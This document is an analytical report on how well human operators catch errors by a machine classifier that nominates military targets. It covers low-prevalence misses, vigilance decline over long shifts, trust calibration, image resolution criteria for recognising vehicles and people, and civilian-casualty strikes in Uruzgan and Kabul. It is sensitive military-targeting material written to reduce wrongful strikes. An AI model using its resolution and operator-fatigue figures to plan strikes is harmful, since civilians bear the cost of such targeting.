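Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often missed rare targets because, after hundreds of "no" answers, they pressed "no" by habit and noticed the target a moment later. They let ten more participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8% of the tools at a prevalence of 50%, 19% at 10% and 27% at 2%. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining effect of prevalence could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had seen most of the missed tools but answered too quickly.

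That conclusion was too broad. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that habit explained radiologists' errors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray scan, while their participants took less than three seconds per picture. An operator who presses "accept" every few seconds is more like the participants. A short delay before an approval takes effect, with a button to cancel it, could stop habitual slips, but it would not help an operator who mistakes a tractor for a tank.

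Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. These lapses are hard to separate from the effects of long shifts.

### Whether operators know that errors are rare

People can only adjust to rarity if they know about it. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold shifted considerably more when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. Operators who confirm targets seldom learn whether they were right, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

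Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect can reverse. When people sort ambiguous objects one at a time and one category becomes rare, they sometimes count more borderline cases as belonging to it. Operators who seldom saw a wrong nomination might likewise become more suspicious of doubtful ones and catch a larger share of the errors. In an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. That task resembles confirming nominations, since participants mostly saw correct matches and had to notice the exceptions. In tests with blood cells and road hazards, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably reverse it.

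These results are only partly reassuring. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback but told them how common targets would be, and misses still tripled. The radiologists had at best partial feedback and knew from experience that cancer is rare. A military that tells its operators that 95% of nominations are correct is also telling them that errors are rare. The Canadian rifle experiments found that accurate figures help people rely on a machine appropriately. But such figures also give operators a reason to approve nominations more readily, so it would be sensible to explain the consequences of a wrong approval at the same time.

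### Rare errors by a machine

Most of this research does not involve a machine. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett wrote in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* that there was "little to no research" on how prevalence affects people who use an automated aid. In their experiment, participants made quick judgments about the length of bars. The aid improved their sensitivity at low prevalence, but they worked less efficiently with it than without it. However, the experiment tested rare targets rather than rare machine mistakes.

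Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, comes closer by varying the machine's accuracy. Eighteen students searched luggage images for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. As accuracy rose, the share of the aid's "Danger" messages that were false fell from 50% to 37% to 21%. The amount by which the d′ of student and machine together exceeded the machine's own also fell, from about 70% to 41% to 11%. Zhou attributes this decline to the aid approaching the students' own ability, which would shrink their contribution even if they looked just as hard for its errors. With six students at each level, the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of rarer errors.

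The closest military studies also did not compare common errors with rare ones. In the US Navy-funded study *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people wearing a headset looked for one object among 48 in a room. For one group, the headset's cue was wrong on 17% of trials. An arrow that pointed straight at the object was among the most helpful cues when right, but people followed it blindly more often when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which soldiers used a cue that was 85% reliable.

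The flight-simulator experiment with Army drone operators compared error rates of 10% and 30%, but the researchers did not report catch rates. In the tank-marking experiment by Monfort and colleagues, people became careless when many icons were false. Catch rates could therefore be low both when operators stop expecting errors and when there are so many errors that operators give up. It is an open question which error rate produces the highest catch rate in target confirmation, and whether soldiers lower their threshold as much as radiologists do. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, but their professionals were all radiologists or security officers.

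### How well the remedies work

Wolfe writes that his group tried a range of remedies, mostly with luggage images, and most failed. The exception was to show participants a burst of pictures in which targets were common and tell them whether each answer was right. In one version, the researchers put ten blocks of 40 such pictures among 1,000 pictures, 2% of which contained a target. Participants remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again, and Wolfe reports some evidence that the method also helps airport screeners.

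For target confirmation, a burst could be a set of practice nominations, half of them wrong, with the answers shown. The 400 practice pictures in that experiment made up more than a quarter of the total, and that much practice would be a heavy burden for a busy targeting cell. Operators would probably also reject more correct nominations afterwards, because bursts shift their threshold for rejecting a nomination without making them better at recognising vehicles.

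Adding a second reader can help, but the effect depends on how the two answers are combined. *Double reading reduces miss errors in low prevalence search* (Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, 2021) reports that a second reader reduces misses when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that catch trials, which add known cases to the workload, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Voting is less promising. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested groups of up to seven people who labelled images, and groups also missed more when targets were rare. At 10% prevalence, pooling the answers raised the miss rate in one study because the individuals already missed more than half of the targets.

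If each reviewer independently catches 50% of the new classifier's errors, a majority vote of three also catches 50%. Requiring two reviewers to both approve catches 75%, which leaves 1.1 wrong approvals instead of the 2.25 with one reviewer. But two reviewers also reject 19% of the correct nominations, compared with 10% for one. The gain shrinks if both reviewers make the same mistakes.

Changing the payoffs directly shifts the threshold for reporting a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that reward weakens the low-prevalence effect. False feedback can have a stronger influence. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed, and Caruso and colleagues report that this reversed the usual bias, making participants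 too ready to report cancer. A military could hardly mislead its operators this way for long, and they might stop believing accurate reports too. Honest instructions about the consequences of errors are easier to sustain, although participants in these studies did not have to weigh missing an enemy against killing a civilian.

The timing of the machine's advice also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested mammogram searches in which cancers were rare, comparing cues that appeared with the image and cues that appeared only after participants had searched it. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the cues, few did. An operator could likewise judge an unlabelled image before seeing the nomination, but this works only if some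 images show objects that the classifier did not nominate. Otherwise the operator knows that every image shows a nominated object and that nearly all nominations are correct.

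## Long shifts and changing trust

An operator's catch rate can also change over time, even if the classifier keeps making the same errors at the same rate. Attention fades during a shift, and trust in the classifier rises and falls over days and weeks.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signs of German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that covers the work of tank crews. In later experiments this decline, which psychologists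 call the vigilance decrement, was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Someone watching the clock does nothing most of the time, whereas a confirming operator has to answer each nomination. A closer laboratory match is the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. They have to hold back a routine key press when the rare digit appears, much as an operator has to break a run of approvals to reject a wrong nomination. The decrement seems to occur even when people have to answer every item. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials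 to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that it occurs in baggage screening and security camera monitoring, and even when people are allowed to confirm or correct their answers.

### Exhaustion or boredom

Researchers disagree about the cause. According to overload theories, constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that people start to do it mindlessly or think about something else.

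Overload theories explain why people find these tasks tiring and frustrating, and why their stress hormones rise. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, underload theories are supported by experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and reported more wandering thoughts as time passed. The theories predict opposite effects from making the task more demanding, but *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites evidence for both. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes often operate together.

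For a targeting cell, the dispute bears on whether a quiet shift or a busy one is more dangerous. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues compared the two in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (2020), which tested 22 US soldiers in a drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map and reported changed symbols and threats for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between.

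At the slow rate, participants' accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. At the fast rate, it averaged 91% and did not fall significantly. A half-hour trial at the slow rate would have measured 90% accuracy, but the error rate was twice as high in the following hour and a half.

This result weakly supports boredom as the explanation. The combined analysis of both rates found no significant effect on accuracy, and on a second day accuracy fell at the fast rate too. The pace the Army hopes for, 72 seconds per decision, is slower than the slow condition, though judging a drone image takes longer than noticing a new symbol.

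### Lost sensitivity, a shifted threshold or a lapse

Researchers often find that observers become more cautious about reporting rare signals over time. For an operator confirming nominations, the rare signal is a wrong nomination, so the same change would mean approving targets on weaker evidence.

Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether observers also lose sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1977 review in which Swets found that observers consistently adopted a stricter reporting threshold but lost sensitivity only in some experiments. A 1995 analysis found a loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues objected that some of these losses could be artefacts. If observers almost never raise a false alarm, their false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so a change of threshold looks like a loss of sensitivity. A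 2021 experiment that varied the strength of the signals found evidence of stricter thresholds, lost sensitivity and lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found evidence of lapses but not of lost sensitivity.

The table shows three ways in which the catch rate in the running example could fall from 80% to 60%.

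| What changes | Wrongful rejection rate | Measured d′ | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (catch rate 80%) | 10% | 2.12 | 81 | 9 |
| The approval threshold drops by 0.59 standard deviations | 3% | 2.12 | 87 | 18 |
| Sensitivity falls | 10% | 1.53 | 81 | 18 |
| Operators approve a quarter of nominations without looking | 7.5% | 1.69 | 83 | 18 |

Each change doubles the number of wrong approvals, but each needs a different remedy. Instructions about the consequences of a wrong approval, or practice with frequent errors, can move a threshold back. They won't help operators who are too tired to tell a tractor from a tank. Those operators need rest or a clearer image. Lapses call for breaks, and for a system that requires operators to approve each target instead of proceeding unless they veto it.

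An assessor can separate these causes only by tracking wrongful rejections as well as the catch rate. Distinguishing a wrongful rejection rate of 7.5% from one of 10% takes about 2,000 correct nominations from each part of the shift.

### Drone crews on long missions

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated drones for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, when a drone found a target, participants used a colour code to label it hostile or friendly, and ordered an attack if it was hostile.

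Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and their ability to stay focused on the task declined over the four hours. Yet four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the winner by switching attention back to the screen at regular intervals. People can evidently look away and still respond to rare events in time. However, the experiment provides little evidence about catch rates, because the colour code gave participants the right answer.

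Real shifts last much longer. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) examines 72 Reaper drone pilots and sensor operators in an understaffed squadron. Leaders often overruled limits on consecutive flying hours to keep the drones in the air. Scheiman and colleagues recommended shortening shifts from 12 hours to 8.

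Earlier surveys support this. Nearly half of the Predator drone crew members surveyed in December 2006 met a diagnostic threshold for daily sleepiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream*. Their squadron had already changed its schedule, but staff shortages and the crews' preferences had kept it from fully adopting the recommended shifts. In a survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews' stress and exhaustion had more to do with long, erratic schedules than with exposure to combat.

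These surveys are old, and they record how tired crews felt rather than how many errors they missed. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a new study of drone operators, but that study is about mental health, including burnout, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Studies that follow video analysts through a full shift of checking machine detections are still hard to find.

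In a simulated radar task described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Normal shifts are much shorter than 66 hours, but shortened sleep also impairs vigilance, and the effect of lost sleep peaks in the early morning. Operators may therefore be less vigilant in the tenth hour of a night shift than in the tenth hour of a day shift.

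### How trust changes with experience

Trust usually grows while a machine appears to work and drops when it visibly fails. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, people's trust fell when a pump developed a fault, then gradually recovered.

A simple count shows how much one failure ought to matter. Suppose an operator begins with no opinion of the classifier and estimates its accuracy as

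(correct nominations seen + 1) ÷ (all nominations seen + 2)

After 50 correct nominations in a row, the estimate is 98%, and one wrong nomination lowers it only to 96%. People often react more strongly, because they expect machines to be nearly perfect and lose confidence when they notice an obvious mistake. An operator who has just seen such a mistake will probably check more carefully for a while and reject more nominations, including correct ones. A trial held soon after a well-known failure could therefore overstate the catch rate for the following months.

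Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that steady performance by a machine can make people less watchful. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, those with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures efficiently with either system.

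The failures in that study were malfunctions the system had missed, so its detection rates do not translate directly into catch rates. The study still suggests that operators who also answer messages or plan missions need to be tested while doing those duties. If they only judge nominations during a trial, they may show none of the complacency that appears in service.

Trust can also change without reflecting the kind of error the machine makes. In a sonar experiment, 50 psychology students judged whether each of 340 seabed images contained a mine. They gave a first answer, saw advice from an automated aid and a supposed human teammate, and then gave a final answer. The aid was wrong on about 31% of images for everyone. For one group, it raised false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other, it raised false alarms on 5.6% and missed mines on 25%.

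Trust in the aid fell over the session in both groups, and the false-alarm rate had no measurable effect on it. But students whose aid raised few false alarms trusted their human teammate more, and became more confident in themselves as the session went on. The researchers suggest that these students found mines the aid had missed and credited their own skill. The students received no feedback after training, so those in the group with more false alarms may have mistaken many of them for real mines.

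False alarms are the errors that matter for confirmation, since each one is a potential wrong nomination. If people cannot recognise them, their trust will not fall. A trust questionnaire halfway through a shift would therefore give little warning that the classifier has started to nominate more civilian objects. The similar ratings from Wilson and colleagues' drone operators also suggest this.

### Why operators cannot calibrate their trust

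Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is. Operators need to learn which nominations were correct to calibrate their trust, but in targeting they seldom do. Footage after a strike may show a burnt truck but not who was in it. Nobody attacks a rejected object, so the operator may never learn whether the rejection was a mistake.

Without this information, operators may judge the classifier by how often they reject its nominations, which can badly mislead them. In the running example, they reject 45 of 135 nominations, so the classifier seems right 67% of the time, which by coincidence is the true rate. If operators lower their approval threshold by one standard deviation, they reject only 21, and the same classifier seems right 84% of the time. They have missed more of its errors and have a new reason to trust it, so they may check even less.

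Checking a few results afterwards may not break this cycle. Suppose 9 of the 90 approved targets are wrong, and investigators establish the truth about 9 of the 90, chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the wrong targets, in which case the operators would hear that every approval checked was correct.

Software updates also make an operator's past experience less useful. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, so an operator could come to trust one version and then place the same trust in a new one that fails on different objects.

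### Measuring the catch rate across a shift

A short trial can miss a decline that becomes serious later. A standard way to model it is logistic regression, which describes the chance p that an operator rejects a wrong nomination:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (minutes since the last break) + c × (hours into the shift) + d × (weeks of use)

Here a reflects the operator's skill and the difficulty of the image, while b, c and d describe how the catch rate changes with time. Suppose the catch rate starts at 80%, c is −0.1, and b and d are zero. After half an hour the catch rate is 79%, too small a change for an ordinary trial to detect. By hour ten it is 60%. The average over a 12-hour shift is 68%, so operators approve 14 of 45 wrongly nominated civilian objects, instead of the 9 they would approve if the catch rate stayed at 80%.

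The decline may not follow this smooth curve. In Kelley and colleagues' slow condition, accuracy dropped early and then levelled off, so assessors should estimate accuracy in the first few half-hours separately before fitting a trend.

To measure these effects, trial organisers would spread wrong nominations across the shift, at unpredictable times and about as rarely as in service. They would randomly assign easy and difficult cases to different hours, because errors on a run of difficult images near the end would look like fatigue. Some shifts should start in the morning and others at night, to separate the effect of hours worked from that of the time of day. Varying when breaks occur would separate the effect of a long stretch without rest from that of a long shift.

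The organisers would repeat this over several weeks, with operators doing it alongside their usual work. Practice could raise the catch rate while growing trust in the classifier lowers it, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Asking operators to judge some images without the classifier's label would help separate the two effects, since practice should improve those judgments too.

About 80 wrong nominations in each of two periods would give a good chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share that operators reject. If 5% of nominations are wrong, 20 operators who each judge 80 nominations in hour ten will see 80 wrong ones between them. Because some operators are consistently better than others, the analysis should compare each person's early and late results. The same analysis of correct nominations would show how the wrongful rejection rate changes.

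### Breaks, alerts and a second operator

Breaks have the best support. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detections and the slowing of responses. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to notice targets, and the researchers recommended limiting shifts to one hour. None of these people were confirming machine nominations, but short breaks are easy to try.

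Rotation to a different job may also help if monotony is the problem, though it offers less rest. Both measures require more operators. If each operator spends 45 minutes of every hour on nominations, keeping 20 on that task at all times requires about 27. A ten-minute break also cannot make up for lost sleep, which is the problem shorter shifts address.

Attempts to keep people alert at their desks have done less well. On the second day of their study, Kelley and colleagues gave some soldiers an extra tracking task and exposed others to bright blue-green light. Neither produced a reliable benefit, although the groups may have been too small to show one. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues played chimes to nine students who supervised simulated drones for four hours. Scores did not improve overall, and some participants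 found the chimes confusing when they were already working. The chimes may have helped the most distracted student. An alert triggered by signs of inattention might work better than one on a fixed schedule.

Adaptive systems do something similar by changing the task as conditions change. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army report on air defence crews who supervise automated systems, cites a 1996 experiment in which shifting work between person and machine gave better results than a fixed division. For target confirmation, the software could occasionally give operators an unlabelled image to classify themselves, so that they practise the judgment they are supposed to contribute. Lim, Choi and colleagues built a drone control station that uses information about where the operator is looking. A similar system could hold back an approval if the operator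 had not looked at the image, but it could not detect someone who looked at a tractor and trusted the label "tank".

A second operator can catch lapses in concentration, because two people rarely have them at the same moment. Staggered shifts would help further by pairing someone in hour ten with someone in hour two. But if months of apparently correct nominations have made both operators trust the classifier too much, they may well approve the same wrong target, even if one of them is rested.

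## What the operator can see

A rested, careful operator with no bias towards the machine will still approve a wrong nomination if the image lacks the detail needed to tell a tractor from a tank. Engineers who design military cameras have studied for decades how much detail people need to make such distinctions. Their methods give a rough estimate of the largest share of wrong nominations an operator could catch from a given image.

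### Detection, recognition and identification

The US Army divides what an observer can make out into levels. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables For Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) revised them for urban warfare. Detection means noticing something that may be of military interest and looking closer, for example by zooming in. Recognition means telling one category of vehicle from another, such as a tank from a personnel carrier. Identification means telling one model from another, such as an American M1A2 from a Russian T-80.

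Detecting an object does not imply that it is military, and false alarms usually come before a real find. Even identifying a vehicle does not establish whose side it is on, because an observer can correctly name the model of a pickup truck without knowing who is driving it.

### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, linked these levels to image sharpness. He measured sharpness as the number of line pairs, each made up of one dark and one light line, that an observer could tell apart across the object. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that a group of observers succeeded half the time with about 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

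A later formula extends the criteria to other success rates:

P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here r is the number of line pairs across the object divided by the number needed for 50% success. A line pair takes up at least two pixels. If each pixel covers 0.2 m, a vehicle with a critical dimension of 2.3 m, about the height of a tank, spans 11.5 pixels, or about 5.8 line pairs. That is enough to recognise its type most of the time, but below the identification criterion.

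Suppose all 45 wrong nominations in the running example are vehicles of this size. Operators reject a wrong nomination if they can make out what the vehicle is. Otherwise they approve it, because they have only the label to go on.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Line pairs across the vehicle | Chance of recognising its type | Chance of identifying its model | Wrong approvals if the type is enough | Wrong approvals if operators need the model |
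|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 11.5 | 99% | 91% | under 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 m | 5.8 | 79% | 41% | 9 | 26 |
| 0.4 m | 2.9 | 26% | 8% | 33 | 41 |

At 0.2 m per pixel, operators who only need to identify a vehicle's type approve 9 civilian vehicles, as in the original example. If the drone films from twice as far away with the same lens, they approve 33, even with the same skill and attention. Detection is almost certain in all three rows, so an operator can clearly see a vehicle and still have little idea what kind it is.

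If operators instead rejected everything they could not make out, they would stop all 45 wrong nominations, but at 0.4 m per pixel they would also reject about 67 of the 90 military vehicles. Commanders need to tell operators which rule to follow, and a test that uses only clear images will not show which rule operators follow when given no instruction.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a decision to attack. Leachtenauer, who reviewed models based on Johnson's work, calculated that 90% success requires 1.75 times as many line pairs as 50%. For identification, that means about 11 line pairs, or a pixel size of roughly 0.1 m for this vehicle.

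### Limits of the criteria and later measures

Johnson intended his figures as rough values for his own branch of the Army. A 1990 revision measured objects in two dimensions and lowered the criteria to 3 line pairs for recognition and 6 for identification. With these values, the chance of recognising the example vehicle at 0.2 m per pixel rises from 79% to 93%, and wrong approvals fall from 9 to 3. An assessor should therefore use the criteria to find where operators will struggle, and measure the catch rate in a trial.

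What an operator can see depends on the scene as well as the number of pixels. Sjaardema and colleagues describe experiments in which detection required 0.5 line pairs against a plain background and 2.5 against a cluttered one. Tanks were harder to tell apart without external fuel drums and other distinctive parts. In a 2008 experiment, software that increased contrast did not significantly improve recognition, possibly because the critical features were too small to appear in the image. Ability also varies between observers. When observers in a 1969 experiment read letters and numbers at the edge of visibility, individual accuracy ranged from 50% to 97%. The criteria predict a group's average performance, so they cannot be used to certify a particular operator.

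Johnson's method also counts only the finest pattern an observer can resolve. Two cameras get the same score if they have the same limit, even if one shows larger shapes with much stronger contrast. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call this a fundamental flaw. Their replacement, the targeting task performance metric, adds up the useful contrast at every level of detail:

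V = (s ÷ R) × ∫ √(C ÷ CTF(ξ)) dξ

In this formula, s is the size of the object, R its distance and C its contrast with the background. The variable ξ is the fineness of a pattern, and CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which someone using the camera and screen can see a pattern that fine. The integral covers only patterns that are visible at contrast C. V50, the value of V for 50% success, replaces Johnson's number of line pairs.

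Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004), in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, found that multiplying Johnson's figures by 2.7 gives approximate V50 values for recognition and identification, so the 6.4 line pairs for identification become about 17. However, there is no universal V50, so researchers have to measure it for each set of objects.

Neither method was designed to rate a whole video clip, but analysts can do this with the Video National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (Video NIIRS), which grades a clip by the tasks a viewer could perform with it. Each task involves movement, so a high grade requires a sufficient frame rate as well as sharp frames, according to *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects* (Young, Bakir and colleagues, 2010). The grades are subjective, but they are useful for checking whether the video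 in a trial was as good as the video in service.

### Armed people and civilians

Self and colleagues write that telling a combatant from a non-combatant "does not fit into the simple hierarchical structure" of levels. An observer has to combine clothing, posture, equipment and carried objects with knowledge of the situation. Their examples include telling a rifle from a rake and a grenade from a mobile phone.

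In *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues measured for the Army in 2010 how much image detail observers need to tell different kinds of people apart. Seven actors dressed as nine kinds of people, including US soldiers, insurgents, labourers and reporters. Each walked in a small square for ten seconds so that the camera recorded every side. The researchers blurred the recordings by different amounts, and observers, most of them active-duty military personnel, chose which of the nine kinds each recording showed. The table gives the V50 for each type of camera. A higher V50 means that observers needed more detail.

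| Camera | Video by day | Video by night | Still image by day | Still image by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave infrared (heat) | 16 | 24 | 63 | 56 |
| Mid-wave infrared (mostly heat) | 17 | 23 | not tested | not tested |
| Short-wave infrared (mostly reflected light) | 11 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Visible light | 12 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Image intensifier | not tested | 11 | not tested | not tested |

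The night figures for the two heat cameras may be too high, because the contrast was outside the model's normal range. With an adjusted measure of contrast, the figures drop to 18 and 16.

Observers needed two to five times as much detail with still images as with video, partly because each still showed only the person's front or left side, whereas the video showed all sides. An interface that gives the operator one small picture of a nominated person may therefore leave out much of the evidence the camera collected.

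Hixson and colleagues' factor of 2.7 gives rough pixel sizes. With a person's size set at 0.75 m, as in Boettcher and colleagues' work, half the observers' answers would be right, after correcting for guessing, at about 6 cm per pixel for daytime thermal video and 1.6 cm per pixel for a still. At the 20 cm per pixel that usually reveals a vehicle's type, a person spans fewer than four pixels.

The experiment was easier than the real task in two ways. Observers first had to score at least 95% on a practice test with clear videos. The actors who played combatants always carried weapons, while those who played civilians carried objects like brooms, shovels and cameras. A villager who owns a rifle would break that pattern, and even a perfectly sharp video would not show why he carries it.

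The best type of camera for viewing vehicles depends on the task. In a 2003 experiment with 12 tanks, described by Sjaardema and colleagues, observers needed 7.5 line pairs with visible light and 11.5 with infrared, possibly because infrared images do not show details such as paint. Detection took less detail with infrared in a 1998 compilation, with averages of 1.8 line pairs in 24 infrared tests and 4.6 in eight visible-light tests. The comparison is loose because those tests differed in clutter, distance and time of day. In a later study, observers of small boats also needed less detail with infrared. Still, a warm vehicle can stand out in an infrared image even when the operator cannot tell what it is. A classifier that works from such images could send operators many nominations that they cannot check.

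### What the video link takes away

The operator may see less than the camera records because the software compresses video before transmission to save bandwidth. Hadar (2008) tested compression ratios down to 10% of the original and found that people generally became worse at finding targets as compression increased. The decline was greater with computer-animated images than with thermal ones. Young and colleagues found that heavier compression also lowered Video NIIRS grades.

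Some military plans involve far heavier compression. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, describe an Army experiment in which 16 people looked for chairs in 1,800 photographs shown at four a second. Each person saw the whole set uncompressed and at compression factors of about 500, 1,000 and 2,000, in an order that varied from person to person. At the highest factor, a photograph of about one megabyte shrinks to some 500 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. Marathe and colleagues published the design before they had analysed the results, so the paper does not give a limit for safe compression. The design is still useful to copy because every participant judged the same photographs at every compression level.

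The kind of image damage matters too. In a 1981 study that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, Air Force photo interpreters rated 250 military scenes. Adding blur to a grainy picture affected their ratings much more than adding grain to a blurry one. If a link cannot carry the full image, engineers may do better to keep the edges sharp and accept some grain.

A low frame rate or a dropout hides movement, which can be the only clue to a small object. In a Predator drone transcript quoted in Cockburn's *Kill Chain*, the camera operator said he could make out rifles only when people moved them, slung them over a shoulder or fired them.

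Delay makes the picture out of date without degrading it. Cockburn reports that video from Afghanistan usually reached drone crews in Nevada two seconds late, and sometimes five. In five seconds a person walks about 7 m, and a vehicle at 10 miles an hour covers 22 m. A child could enter the area around a target before the operator sees the child approach.

Zooming in restores detail but narrows the view. An image 640 pixels wide covers 128 m of ground at 20 cm per pixel, but only about 40 m at the 6 cm per pixel that observers needed to tell kinds of people apart. The operator therefore can't see the whole road and make out the people in one truck at the same time.

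The screen can also lose detail that the link delivered. If the interface shrinks that 640-pixel frame to a thumbnail 160 pixels wide, the vehicle from the example spans fewer than three pixels, and an operator would recognise its type about 5% of the time. Enlarging the thumbnail will not help unless the software uses the original image.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, when aircraft began tracking vehicles several miles away. US helicopters later attacked three of them. U.S. Forces Afghanistan (2010) reported up to 23 Afghans killed and 12 injured. According to Cockburn, the passengers included six or seven women and four children under six.

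The soldiers on the ground suspected that the vehicles were bringing Taliban reinforcements, and a drone crew had to check that suspicion on video, much as an operator checks a machine's nomination, although no classifier was involved. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), an essay based on the investigation's records, recounts that a gunship's infrared camera showed "trucks full of hot spots". The gunship's commander could not tell who the people were and asked the Predator crew to look. The Predator's pilot reported that they were carrying objects the crew could not identify.

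The crew then guessed at what they could not see. When the camera operator noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests, the pilot explained them as weapons hidden under clothing, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The crew treated not seeing weapons as a sign of weapons. Analysts in Florida who watched the same video reported one child and then two. The crew doubted them, and the pilot told the ground force about two "possible" children. By the time of the attack, the count had become one adolescent and no women.

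Poor images explain only part of this, because the analysts saw children in the same video the crew was watching. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the military investigation called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that the crew had ignored or played down contrary information. The crew did not correct their first impression even though they tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours, 175 times as long as the 72 seconds per decision implied by the Army's targeting goal.

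The helicopter crews were closer and could look directly, so they might have provided an independent check. But Cockburn writes that they were told only that there were at least three weapons and 21 men of military age, and that they were clear to fire; nobody mentioned children. They stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. An infrared image would not have shown the colours.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, senior officers say drone video has greatly improved their ability to tell friend from foe. The article adds that the video can also lead commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing.

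### Kabul in 2021 and Barisha in 2019

On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed as many as 10 civilians, including up to seven children, according to the Defense Department, now called the Department of War. Three days earlier, a bombing had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that another attack was coming. The military believed it was striking the planners, but later concluded that the vehicle and the dead probably had no link to the Islamic State's Afghan branch.

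In this case the strike team missed at least one child, who appeared in surveillance video of the area about two minutes before the launch, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Droned Out*. The general who investigated the strike said that the child would have been easy to miss in real time. NBC News' *Pentagon review found that footage showed child present* reports that his team also noted that they had considerable time to assess the information, unlike the people carrying out the strike.

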